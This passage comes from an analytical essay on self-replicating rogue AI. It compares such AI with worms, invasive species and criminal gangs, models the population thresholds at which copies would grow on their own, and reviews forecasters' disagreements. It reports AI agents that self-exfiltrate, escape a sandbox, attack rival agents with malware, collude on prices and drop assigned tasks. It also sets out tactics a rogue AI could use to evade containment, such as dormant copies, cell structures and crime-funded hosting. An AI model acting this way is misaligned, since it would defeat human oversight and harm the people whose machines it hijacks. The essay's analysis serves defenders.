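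Defenders therefore have reason to favor measures that raise losses everywhere. To push a population of 1,000 below 463, they would have to remove 54 percent of it at once. If they could double the loss rate instead, the population would shrink without a mass removal. Breaking up the collaboration would also help, since isolated copies multiply only if each is good enough alone. Cutting a rogue AI's communications could therefore do more than Conficker's record suggests, provided its copies depended on one another.

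Repeated arrivals can push a population over the threshold. Let *κ* be 1 and *μ* be 0.2, which gives the *p*_crit of 0.20 in the example, and start with 16 copies. If people launch two new copies during each attempt, the population levels off at about 22. If they launch ten, it passes the threshold of 463 after about 70 attempts and can then grow without new launches. For most of that time, the population would look like a small nuisance that survived only because people kept launching copies.

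### Testing the model's assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka describe this as a toy theory and do not expect precise predictions from it. For instance, they assume that the loss rate is the same at every population size. A larger population might attract more attention, which would raise the loss rate. Suppose the rate stayed at its original level until the population passed 463 but had doubled by 10,000. At that size, attempts would succeed 28 percent of the time, short of the 40 percent needed, so growth would stop before the population reached 10,000. Alternatively, the loss rate might fall as the population grew. A security team that can clean 50 machines a week removes half of a population of 100 but only 1 percent of a population of 5,000.

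Hosts also never become scarce in the model, so the ten-thousandth copy finds one as easily as the tenth. Real copies would probably take the most powerful and worst-defended machines first. If this halved *κ*, *p*_crit would double, which would affect the critical population as much as doubling the loss rate. "Takeoff" in this model therefore means that a population starts to grow by itself, and forecasters can infer little from it about how large the population gets.

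It is harder to estimate how much useful work many copies do together, since they may repeat each other's searches or spend their time reading messages. Crawley and Tanaka try three alternatives. If useful work grows only as *N*^0.72, the critical population rises to about 1,714. If work levels off because everything passes through a shared bottleneck, the critical population is about 550, but no population can grow if *β* is below 0.026. If crowding makes very large groups less productive, populations grow only when they have between 761 and 2,610 copies. A group that could divide into separate teams would avoid this upper limit.

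Another problem is that the equation follows the average population, which can be misleading when growth depends on one joint attempt at a time. With *κ* at 1 and *μ* at 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. At about 2,900 copies, one attempt in four succeeds, and the average population grows by 5 percent per attempt. But a population with one success and three failures is 8 percent smaller after the four attempts. A few lucky populations raise the average while the typical one shrinks, so the size at which takeoff becomes likely could be far above 463. The difference is small if a success adds only a few percent to the population.

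The most important gap is the lack of data on real agent populations. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a benchmark in which agents write exploits for known flaws, *β* was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. On difficult web searches, it was between 0.113 and 0.328. Many other curves would fit three points equally well, and neither benchmark tests whether agents can add members to their population. Crawley and Tanaka also cite an experiment in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. This supports the general shape of the curve, but for a different task.

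| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| *p*_ref of 0.15 | 90 |
| Loss rate doubled, or *κ* halved | 1.7 million |
| *β* of 0.069 (highest on the exploit benchmark) | 88 |
| *β* of 0.025 (lowest on the exploit benchmark) | 1,780 |
| Useful work grows as *N*^0.72 | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off | 550 |
| Large groups become less productive | 761, with an upper limit of 2,610 |

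Better experiments would narrow this range only slowly. If researchers ran 100 trials and saw ten successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for *p*_ref would run from about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. Even if everything else were known exactly, the critical population could then be anywhere from about 40 to 1,900.

The theory is still a reason not to rely on tests of small groups. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka propose that laboratories test progressively larger populations in controlled environments, re-estimate the critical population for each new model, and keep deployments below it. Given the margins above, a laboratory following this advice would need to stay far below its best estimate.

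### How invaders do on the four tests

Invasive species adapt through natural selection, as pathogens do, and the time this takes may explain some of the long lags before they spread. Many also have an early advantage because nothing in the new place has evolved to eat them or compete with them. A rogue AI would have a similar advantage over defenders who had never faced one, but the advantage would probably be shorter because security teams can change their methods within days, much faster than native species can evolve.

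The comparison is strongest on resource needs. An AI copy on a hijacked machine uses hardware and electricity that somebody else pays for, much as a weed uses soil, water and sunlight that are already there. Crawley and Tanaka point to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent. Some invasive species multiply and then collapse, a pattern Blackburn and colleagues call "boom and bust". An AI population would be less likely to collapse by exhausting its resources, since running a model doesn't use up the processor. However, the owners of the hijacked machines may notice a slow server or a large electricity bill.

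The comparison is weakest on intent. Muskrats and weeds, like pathogens, do not plan, hide from the people looking for them, or bargain. A rogue AI that knew it needed many copies could keep them inactive to reduce losses, then try to spread once it had enough of them or a better model to run. It could also pay a person to host it. Either tactic would change *μ*, *κ* and *p*(*N*), which the model treats as properties of the copies and their surroundings, unaffected by any plan.

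The record of invasive species control strongly supports acting while a population is small, and suggests that defenders who miss that chance may have to pay for control indefinitely. They may also find it hard to tell when they have finished. California declares a weed eradicated only after three consecutive years without a plant, because buried seeds can sprout after the visible plants are gone. No such waiting period could confirm that a rogue AI was gone, because a stored file of weights does not decay like a seed.

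## How well do criminal organizations fit?

Criminal organizations are the only one of the four classes whose members can guess what defenders will do next and change their plans in response, so they provide the best evidence on how a population with intent survives. They usually want money, and they earn it, hide from the police and regroup after arrests. Terrorist groups belong in this class too. They want political change more than money, but they hide in similar ways, and researchers have recorded how hundreds of them ended.

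The drawback of using criminal organizations as a reference class is that they consist of people, who take years to learn a skill, quarrel over money and fear prison. Some of their history reflects those limits, which copies of an AI may not share.

### Arrests and recovery

Police often try to break up a criminal organization by arresting its leader or its best-connected members. In 2014, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot tested this approach with Dutch police intelligence on people who grew and sold cannabis. They mapped who worked with whom and in what role, then simulated how the network recovered when members were removed. According to *Statistical physics of crime* (2014), a review of mathematical research on crime, every strategy they tried either failed or made the network more efficient. Duijn and his colleagues concluded that police are likely to succeed only very early in a network's growth.

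*The Paradox of Intervention* (Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), a later Dutch study, used police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to model how criminals choose whom to work with. Each simulated person forms or drops links by weighing the benefit of working with others against the risk. The researchers then simulated arresting up to 20 members at once or turning them into informants. Many networks returned to their previous level of crime. Arresting people who connected otherwise separate groups worked best, but its effects also faded. Some interventions led to more crime among people with fewer links to one another, so the police would have seen less of the network even as crime rose.

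Both studies simulated the arrests, and police files cover only the people the police know about. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025) describes frequent flaws in how criminal data are collected and interpreted. Still, real events are consistent with the studies' results. In 2020, police in France, Britain and the Netherlands made more than 800 arrests in Operation Venetic. Van Elteren and colleagues note that Dutch authorities reported massive drug seizures in Rotterdam only months later, and that British drug markets quickly rebounded to record levels. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* notes that jailing a criminal cuts only some of that person's relationships, which may be one reason the trade continued.

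*Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015) models an organization that keeps recruiting while police work their way toward its leader. In the model, the faster the organization recruits, the less likely the police are to eradicate it, and if they catch the leader at all, they do so early. A population of AI copies could grow much faster than a gang, which strengthens the case for acting early. But the copies might have no leader, in which case nothing would correspond to an early arrest.

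The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) reports that van Elteren and colleagues recommend repeated interventions that follow a network as it changes, instead of single large operations. That advice would also apply to a rogue AI, provided defenders could still find the copies after the first attempt.

### How terrorist groups end

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), from the US research organization RAND, has the largest count of endings. It examined 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of those that ended, 43 percent joined the political process, and 40 percent ended because police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. ASIS International's *The End of Terror* (2013) gives the remainder as 10 percent that achieved their aims and 7 percent that lost to military force.

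These figures cover only the 268 groups that ended. The other 380 had split or were still active. Policing ended about 107 groups, or one in six of all 648, so a forecaster who took 40 percent as the chance that police would end a group would overstate that chance by more than a factor of two.

Political settlement, the most common ending, is also the hardest to apply to AI. Groups with narrow political goals were the most likely to settle with a government. A rogue AI could settle only if it wanted something people could grant, and if an agreement with one copy bound the others. Policing accounts for 70 percent of the other endings, but it worked through the loss of key members, and a population of interchangeable copies may not have key members.

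Jones and Libicki also found that the largest groups lasted longer than the smallest and achieved their goals more often. This fits the idea that size helps a population survive, although some groups may have been large because they had lasted long enough to grow.

### Ransomware after police action

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. They are a closer match for a rogue AI than drug traffickers are, because the gangs and the AI work on the same networks and depend on computers that other people own. Many gangs rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds.

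LockBit was the largest of these gangs until early 2024, when an international police operation seized data, disrupted its servers and led to several arrests. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) says that LockBit had accounted for 20 to 30 percent of all victims listed on leak sites, where gangs name the organizations they have attacked. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* notes that the agencies took care to call the operation a "disruption" and not a "takedown".

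That caution was justified. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) lists LockBit among the gangs that had stopped naming new victims by mid-2025, but LockBit relaunched that September. In the first quarter of 2026 it named 163 victims, about 8 percent of all those named and the fourth most of any gang. The recovery then weakened. Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* counts 15 new victims in the 30 days to November 16, 2026, down from an average of 54 a month in the first quarter.

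Police therefore did lasting damage to LockBit, but not to ransomware as a whole. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (2025) explains that police mostly target a gang's core members and infrastructure, while affiliates move to another gang or start their own. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) reports a record 93 active gangs in that quarter.

| Quarter | Victims named per month | Active gangs | Share of victims named by the ten largest |
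|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 326 | 51 | 68% |
| Third, 2025 | 520–540 | 85 | 57% |
| First, 2026 | 707 | 71 | 71% |
| Second, 2026 | 713 | 93 | Well over half |

The counts rely on the gangs' own claims, some of which may be recycled or false, but it is hard to explain a doubling in two years by false or recycled claims alone. Some of the growth came from a new gang, The Gentlemen, founded by an affiliate of the Qilin gang who left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The Gentlemen had no victims in August 2025 and 166 in the first quarter of 2026. Its founder had experience from several earlier gangs, and it had a stock of about 14,700 already compromised devices.

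The typical lifetime of a gang may help predict how long one population of AI copies would last. The survival of the ransomware trade is a better guide to whether rogue AI would remain a problem after defenders removed that population, since other people could launch the same open-weight model again.

The income figures are more encouraging, since ransom payments were probably about the same in 2025 as in 2024. The research company Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments in 2025, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* describes as the second yearly fall in a row. However, The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the first estimate for 2024 rose from $813 million to $892 million as Chainalysis traced more payments. The company expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million.

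Even so, claimed attacks rose by 50 percent, so income per attack fell by about a third. Only 28 percent of victims paid, a record low, though TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* puts the median payment at $59,556, up from $12,738 the year before. Refusing to pay reduces income whichever gang is behind the attack, whereas arrests affect one gang at a time.

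A rogue AI would need only a small part of this money. One percent of the 2025 total, $8.2 million, would rent hardware for roughly 470 to 940 copies of Qwen3.6-27B for a year at the prices given earlier. The AI would first have to collect the money and find someone willing to accept it, which no AI system in the published experiments has done at that scale.

### Secrecy and efficiency

A secret organization has to decide how many of its members should know one another, and more secrecy usually means less efficiency. If all the members of a ten-person group know one another, a message can reach everyone in one step, but one arrest can expose the other nine. If they form a line in which each knows only their neighbors, an arrest exposes at most two others. However, a message then takes nine steps to travel from one end to the other, and an arrest in the middle splits the group in two.

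Criminals often give up efficiency to avoid detection. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability* analyzed a criminal network recorded by Brazilian police, with 23,666 people and 35,913 links, or about three links per person. The study attributes the network's low density and efficiency to its members' need to hide from the police, and the lack of very well-connected people partly to the limits of human cognition. Some links may also be missing because the police never discovered them. *Transnational Criminal Enterprise* describes a much smaller case, in which a Chinese producer of falsified medicines told his European buyer that only five people on his side knew about their business.

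Law-abiding organizations face the same problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies could protect their research secrets. Basic precautions cost little. Defending against leading states would mean dividing staff into closed compartments and restricting their travel and communication, which would probably change how the whole company works.

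This drawback comes partly from people being slow. If each person in the line takes a day to pass on a message, the message reaches the end in nine days. If each AI copy takes five seconds, it gets there in 45 seconds, so a chain too slow for a gang to use might hardly delay an AI.

A rogue AI that copies itself also mostly avoids the difficulties of recruitment. A gang that loses a member has to approach somebody who might talk to the police. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis* notes that replacements often come from relatives and existing contacts, which limits the choice. A new copy of an AI does not need persuading and can start with everything the old one knew.

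Copies may also be able to coordinate without sending messages, in which case defenders who trace messages would find none. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents selling identical goods kept prices up after the researchers removed every direct channel between them. They watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny.

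Yet AI systems still make worse decisions when information is divided among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and split the relevant facts among them. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option, so to choose correctly, the agents had to mention facts that only one of them knew. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. For most models, groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, even though the agents could talk freely. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

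The capture of one member is a greater danger to a group of AI copies than to a gang. An arrested gang member knows only part of the organization and may refuse to talk. A captured copy that runs its own model contains the same weights as the others, and defenders can run it many times to see what it does in different situations. Similarity lets copies coordinate without communicating, so secrecy would slow a rogue AI less than it slows a gang. But the same similarity would make the remaining copies easier to predict once one is captured.

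### Which human group would the copies match?

Criminals range from a teenager with a downloaded program to organizations with hundreds of staff. RAND (2024) ranks hacking operations more specifically, using five levels of operational capacity based on people, time and money. Its researchers consulted experts to define the levels, which were meant to help AI companies protect their model weights. The levels mark points on a continuous scale.

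| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacking |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic professional attack |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal hacking group |
| 4 | 100, from a range of professions | One year | $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state |
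| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | A leading state's top priority |

If only headcount mattered, AI copies would rise through these levels cheaply. Renting the hardware to run 100 copies of Qwen3.6-27B for a year would cost about $0.9 million to $1.8 million, well below the budget for level 4, and the copies would work without sleep.

Skill is harder to add than working hours. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws and shared their results on a forum. The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and the group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41. Even if the number of flaws found rose in proportion to the number of agents, matching the Mythos Preview group would take about 290 Opus agents. A large population of small open-weight models might therefore match level 4 in working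 hours but only level 1 or 2 in skill.

Attackers at the upper levels also have advantages that an AI would not gain by making more copies of itself. A state has legal cover, access to communication networks and people who can enter a building. RAND's experts considered 38 ways of stealing a model's weights and judged eight infeasible below level 4. An AI might not even have a level 1 attacker's budget, since Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number.

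A forecaster should therefore rate a population's numbers, skill, money and physical reach separately. Large numbers can make up for some lack of skill, because RAND's ratings estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds. If each of 100 copies had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking into a company, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded. That chance would be lower if the copies all tried the same thing.

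### Adaptation, resources, intent and defenders

Criminal organizations adapt by reasoning, as an AI would. After the police operation, the United States' share of LockBit's victims fell from more than half to about 21 percent in early 2026. Check Point Research suspects that the gang is avoiding countries that pursue ransomware aggressively, but says LockBit may instead have attracted affiliates from other places. LockBit needed about a year and a half to relaunch. Copies of an AI that had kept their files could return much sooner, so criminal organizations are a better guide to what an AI might do under pressure than to how long it would take.

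The two differ more in what they need. A gang can replace a server in an afternoon but may struggle to replace a trusted specialist, whereas a rogue AI that runs its own model can copy itself but has to find another powerful machine to run the copy. Both might buy from the same suppliers. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* argues that the services behind ransomware, such as hosting companies that ignore complaints and brokers who sell access to hacked networks, are easier to disrupt than the gangs themselves. Closing them would also hinder an AI that had to cover its own costs.

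Criminal organizations resemble rogue AI in intent more closely than the other classes do. Criminals keep a goal while changing their methods, and they can wait. But most of them want money, and this restrains them. Large ransomware gangs, for example, invest in tools that restore a victim's files, because nobody would pay otherwise. An AI that wanted money only to rent hardware might show similar restraint. An AI that had been told to spread, or to finish some unrelated task, would not have this reason to keep its victims in business.

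The record on defender response mostly concerns measures against people, but it also includes a warning that crime can return after defenders succeed. *Statistical physics of crime* describes a simulated game with criminals, inspectors who give up some of their own payoff to catch them, and ordinary people who do neither. When inspectors give up little and crime gains little, each group becomes common in turn. Inspectors drive out the criminals, ordinary people then do better than inspectors because they keep their full payoff, and crime returns once few inspectors are left. The model is very simple, but security budgets also tend to shrink in quiet years, and a rogue AI might be able to wait until they do.

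### Prison, deterrence and informants

Imprisoning a criminal removes that person's skills and contacts from the organization, but shutting down one copy of an AI removes neither if other copies have the same files. However, police need evidence, a trial and often an extradition to imprison somebody, and TRM Labs notes that the people who run the top ransomware gangs mostly live in Russia or other places that Western police cannot reach. A copy runs on hardware that the owner can switch off without a trial, which could take seconds if the owner is a cloud company. If the owner will not cooperate, or doesn't know about the copy, defenders have to do something like police work.

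Deterrence may fail for a related reason. A criminal who is caught can lose years of life to prison, but a copy pursuing a goal loses little by being caught if other copies will carry on with it. It could therefore take risks that a sensible criminal would avoid. Threats might still deter the population as a whole if being noticed by defenders would set back the shared goal.

Informants are among the most effective tools police have against secret groups. *Statistical physics of crime* reports that when people played a game about crime in experiments, informants reduced crime even more than the theory had predicted. A copy of a rogue AI has no family to protect or sentence to reduce, so the usual inducements would not work. Defenders could instead study a captured copy, or pose as one and send the others false information.

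Some evidence supports this second idea. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated police action using data on 16,847 drug sales between 7,295 users of a darknet market. Removing the most important users worked if police could reach a large part of the network. If they could reach only a small part, flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more sales. AI agents can also be misled. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Deception might therefore work much better against small models than against strong ones.

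### Would copies cooperate?

A criminal organization needs its members to work together, and forecasts about rogue AI often assume that copies would do so because they are identical. There is reason to doubt this because, in the experiment mentioned earlier from Anthropic's August 2026 study, agents translating one program into different languages wrote malware to attack their rivals.

Each run had three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, with the program on a fourth. The researchers did 120 runs with each model. All the models soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

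Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though in some, one agent had first won by force and then restored the others' access. Agents that made peace often removed their malware and asked for a human to step in. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had assigned.

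The fights broke out because the instances had incompatible instructions, even though they had the same weights. Copies that all had the same goal would lack this cause of conflict at first. They might still come into conflict later if they rewrote their own instructions, recruited AI systems that already had other tasks, or competed for the same processors. In another Anthropic experiment, agents competing for a shared system with limited capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.

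There is also plenty of evidence that AI agents can cooperate. In the pricing experiments, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites the OpenAI agents that coordinated to hack another company, and a hacking group that got around safeguards by splitting an attack among several agents. Fighting among copies is a reason to doubt that a thousand of them would act as one organization, but defenders should not count on such fighting, especially since the strongest model in Anthropic's test nearly always made peace. A lasting split might not help defenders much either. The dispute at Qilin did not put the departing affiliate out of business, and two populations of copies that had stopped cooperating could each keep spreading.

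## Why do forecasters disagree about which comparison to use?

Forecasters can agree about how computer worms spread and how gangs survive but still disagree about which record applies to AI. A 2024 exchange shows how this happens, because several researchers argued about roughly the same hypothetical AI system and gave their reasons.

### An argument on LessWrong

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people worried about AI were paying too little attention to systems that copy themselves in the wild, and he called for a nonproliferation treaty. Segerie worked at CeSIA, an AI safety center in Paris, and published the post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. "Adaptation" in the title means that the system can change itself to avoid detection and shutdown.

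Segerie compared such an AI to an intelligent virus that could become endemic, and later to a species that competes with humans for energy and space. The second comparison resembles an invasive species, though he did not use the term. He gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to hide and resist shutdown would set off an irreversible, gradual loss of human control.

In his account, growth depends on money. He reasoned that if a processor costs a dollar an hour to rent, an AI that can steadily earn a dollar an hour starts something like an exponential process, which he expected to level off eventually. But a dollar an hour only keeps one copy running. A copy that earned $1.10 an hour would need 70 days to save a week's rent for a second copy. One commenter doubted that even this surplus would last, arguing that companies would run replicating AI under their own control and compete until AI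 services sold for about what they cost to provide. The commenter was in effect comparing a rogue AI to a small business in a crowded market, which is not one of the usual four reference classes.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that autonomous replication was not a very compelling threat. He argued that a rogue AI would live on the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to find it. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far less computing power. Once it spent a lot of money, it would also have to fool the police. Ngo named no reference class, but his description sounds like a criminal organization, which suggests he had one in mind. He was more worried about the millions of AI systems that people would deploy on purpose, some for very sensitive tasks.

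Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that replication alone was not that dangerous, but he worried about what would happen if governments or companies decided to slow AI development. Ordinary AI projects need employees, which makes them easier to find and stop, while a rogue AI could keep improving itself. Greenblatt guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on such a slowdown could also severely restrict rogue AIs. He added that the AIs would be easier to detect as they made more copies, and that stopping an AI from paying for computing is relatively easy, even though stopping it from committing crimes is hard.

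Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, thought it might be quite tough to shut down a rogue AI completely. He wrote that insurgencies and hacker networks have been very difficult to eliminate, even with a lot of resources. A rogue AI could work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements.

RAND's count of terrorist groups gives Wijk some support. Policing had ended only about one in six, and the largest groups outlasted the smallest, which is some evidence against Ngo's claim that size makes a group easier to stop. But unlike terrorist groups, a rogue AI may have to rent servers from companies that can close its accounts.

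Wijk's argument also depends on the cells being different from one another. If defenders had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of 100 cells, they would find all of them less than 1 percent of the time. But copies with the same weights may well make the same mistakes, so finding one cell could lead defenders to the rest.

Ngo and Wijk used much the same reference class but asked different questions. Ngo asked whether a rogue AI could become important while hiding, and Wijk asked whether anyone could get rid of it completely. Wijk declined to predict that rogue AIs would rival well-funded companies or cause a massive disaster. Some criminal organizations survive for decades without taking over a country, so Ngo and Wijk could both be right.

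### A skeptic who starts from worms

The security engineer Chris Rohlf reached a much lower estimate. In *AI Replication* (2024), he treats internet worms as the precedent for self-replicating AI and gives several reasons why they became rare. Like Halstead and Righetti, he mentions better security, but he adds that exploits became valuable to spies and criminals, who prefer stealth to the attention a worm attracts. He also notes that the computers on the internet became less alike.

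These reasons apply unevenly to AI. Someone who paid a million dollars for an exploit wants to save it for an important target, but an AI that can write another the next day has less reason to. Differences between computers are also a much smaller obstacle to a worm like Toronto's.

Rohlf's main argument about AI was that an agent can examine the sandbox it runs in, the isolated environment meant to contain it, but cannot examine a distant company's servers in the same way. He therefore considered sandbox escape the more tangible short-term worry. Human attackers also lack this access to remote servers, which is why they often rely on phishing or insiders. The OpenAI incident of 2026 fits his point about sandboxes better than his point about remote servers, because the agents escaped their test environment and then also broke into Hugging Face.

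Rohlf concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. An AI would need either to exploit systems in real time, which no model could then do well enough, or to earn money and spend it on resources without help. His forecast has held so far, but the first of these obstacles no longer supports it. Less than two years after he made it, the Toronto worm wrote exploits during its attack, though on a laboratory network. The money obstacle has held up better, since Claude Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number.

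His view of how an AI could make money was less reassuring than his conclusion. He thought that small online jobs could probably earn an AI enough to keep going, and that crime could earn it far more. He also doubted that the threat of arrest would deter an AI, because there is "no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". Although he started from worms, he needed a second reference class, cybercriminals, to discuss how an AI would support itself.

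### The reception of Anthropic's warning

Anthropic's October 2026 report on small models and household devices started a more public argument. Zhou and Freeman envision the replicator as a worm that, unlike ordinary malware, could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a precedent, Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes.

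Stanciuc estimates that a network as large as Kimwolf, with about two million hijacked devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Palisade ran each copy of Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s, so the network would have enough computing power for only about 20 copies. Internet providers could also notice copies sending large files between devices that do not normally communicate, and quarantine the affected customers.

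Critics still thought the warning went too far. Nolan reports that Kurtzer, who had said the experiment was engineered to succeed, told the researchers to "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) says that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, reacted more mildly and treated the report as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

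The Dispute Index also points out a limit of the spreading test. The emulated devices could not hold the model that controlled the worm, so the researchers hosted it on another server. This matters a great deal for the choice of class. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off, but the one in their spreading test had such a point. Defenders could have cut it off from its server, much as Conficker's opponents cut that worm off from its authors. In the separate test on 15 TV boxes, a model ran without a central server, but it did not spread.

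Bordoloi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Self-Replicating AI Warning*, raised the charge of fear-mongering. He questions how an AI worm of several gigabytes could fit inside a TV box, when the Morris worm had only 99 lines of code. The 15-box test partly answers this objection, but the boxes together produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 40-token command would take more than a minute and a half. Three days before the report came out, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction can serve as advertising for the technology's power.

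The company's commercial interest is a good reason to check its experiments closely, but it does not settle whether small models will learn to spread. The company also pointed out that two million devices add up to only 40 processors, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to frighten people.

Both sides of this dispute mostly accept malware as the comparison. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems", and Zhou and Freeman build on the history of computer worms. They disagree about whether the experiments show that AI has changed what malware can do.

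### Different systems and different outcomes

Forecasters disagree partly because they imagine different AI systems. Ngo thought that autonomous replication by superintelligent AI "would be pretty terrible", and that people overrated the danger only for models around or slightly above human level. Rohlf was writing about the models of 2024 and their near successors, while Zhou and Freeman were writing about models that might fit on a few TV boxes.

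| Writer | AI system in mind | Outcome in question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie | Able to earn money, hide and resist shutdown | Gradual loss of human control | Viruses and a competing species (named) |
| Ngo | Around or slightly above human level | Becoming important beside the leading companies' AI | Criminal organizations (inferred) |
| Wijk | Around human level | Surviving a determined effort at removal | Insurgencies and hacker networks (named) |
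| Rohlf | Models of 2024 and near successors | Replicating autonomously at all | Worms and cybercriminals (named) |
| Zhou and Freeman | Small open-weight models | Spreading across household devices | Worms (named) |

The choice of class depends largely on how capable the AI is. A small model that can barely install itself on another device has a lot in common with a worm. One that can plan for months and manage money is more like a criminal organization. None of the four classes includes anything nearly as capable as a superintelligence.

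The same comparison can also support very different forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* reports a warning that a swarm of AI systems could be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's own researchers describe a botnet with the computing power of 40 processors. A swarm that could take over the internet would presumably need much better models than the ones that fit on TV boxes, so we can infer little about the size of the danger from the word "botnet".

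Forecasters can also appear to disagree because they are predicting different outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both estimate a 40 percent chance of an outbreak within five years, a 25 percent chance that an outbreak leaves behind a population nobody can remove, and a 5 percent chance that such a population causes a catastrophe. If a journalist asks one about an outbreak and the other about a catastrophe that starts this way, they will answer 40 percent and 0.5 percent, even though they agree on all three estimates.

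Segerie's 60 percent can be misread this way because it applies only if an AI can already hide and resist shutdown. Someone who gave that condition a 2 percent chance could accept his 60 percent and still put the risk of losing control by this route at 1.2 percent. Rohlf's "extremely low" refers to the chance that the replication happens at all.

The best reference class also depends on the outcome being forecast. Computer worms provide the best data on outbreaks, while invasive species and criminal organizations are more informative about long-term survival. None of the four classes includes a case of permanent loss of human control.

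Forecasters also disagree about whether an AI can have motives. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI?* (2026) suggests that people fear a machine's desires more than its intelligence, and asks whether a machine can want anything. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks it can. In a 2025 lecture, he told the story of a chatbot that learned researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. Forecasters persuaded by this story have a reason to compare rogue AI to criminal organizations, while those who think machines want nothing may prefer to compare it to worms or pathogens. They do not need to settle this question, however, because the test of intent concerns only how a machine behaves.

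*Elias Schmied's Shortform* questions whether people should try to remove a rogue AI population at all. Schmied thinks there is a pretty good chance that a swarm of escaped AIs would not be deeply hostile, and he opposes hunting down every copy. If he is right, the most useful comparison from the history of terrorism may be the groups that joined the political process. Forecasters would first need some way to tell a friendly swarm from one that was pretending, and experience with computer worms and invasive plants gives them no practice at that.

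### Professional experience

Professional background probably influences which reference class a forecaster thinks of. Security engineers like Rohlf know how often attacks fail on unfamiliar networks, and they remember predicted disasters that never came, such as the Michelangelo virus. AI safety researchers have watched models pass one supposed limit after another and tend to think about what the next model will do.

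This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and there are clear exceptions. Staniford and colleagues were security researchers, and their alarming 2002 forecast about fast worms soon came true. Ngo, Greenblatt and Wijk all worked on AI and still disagreed. Whether someone works in security may help predict which examples they will use, but it predicts their estimate poorly.

### The quarrel over the outside view

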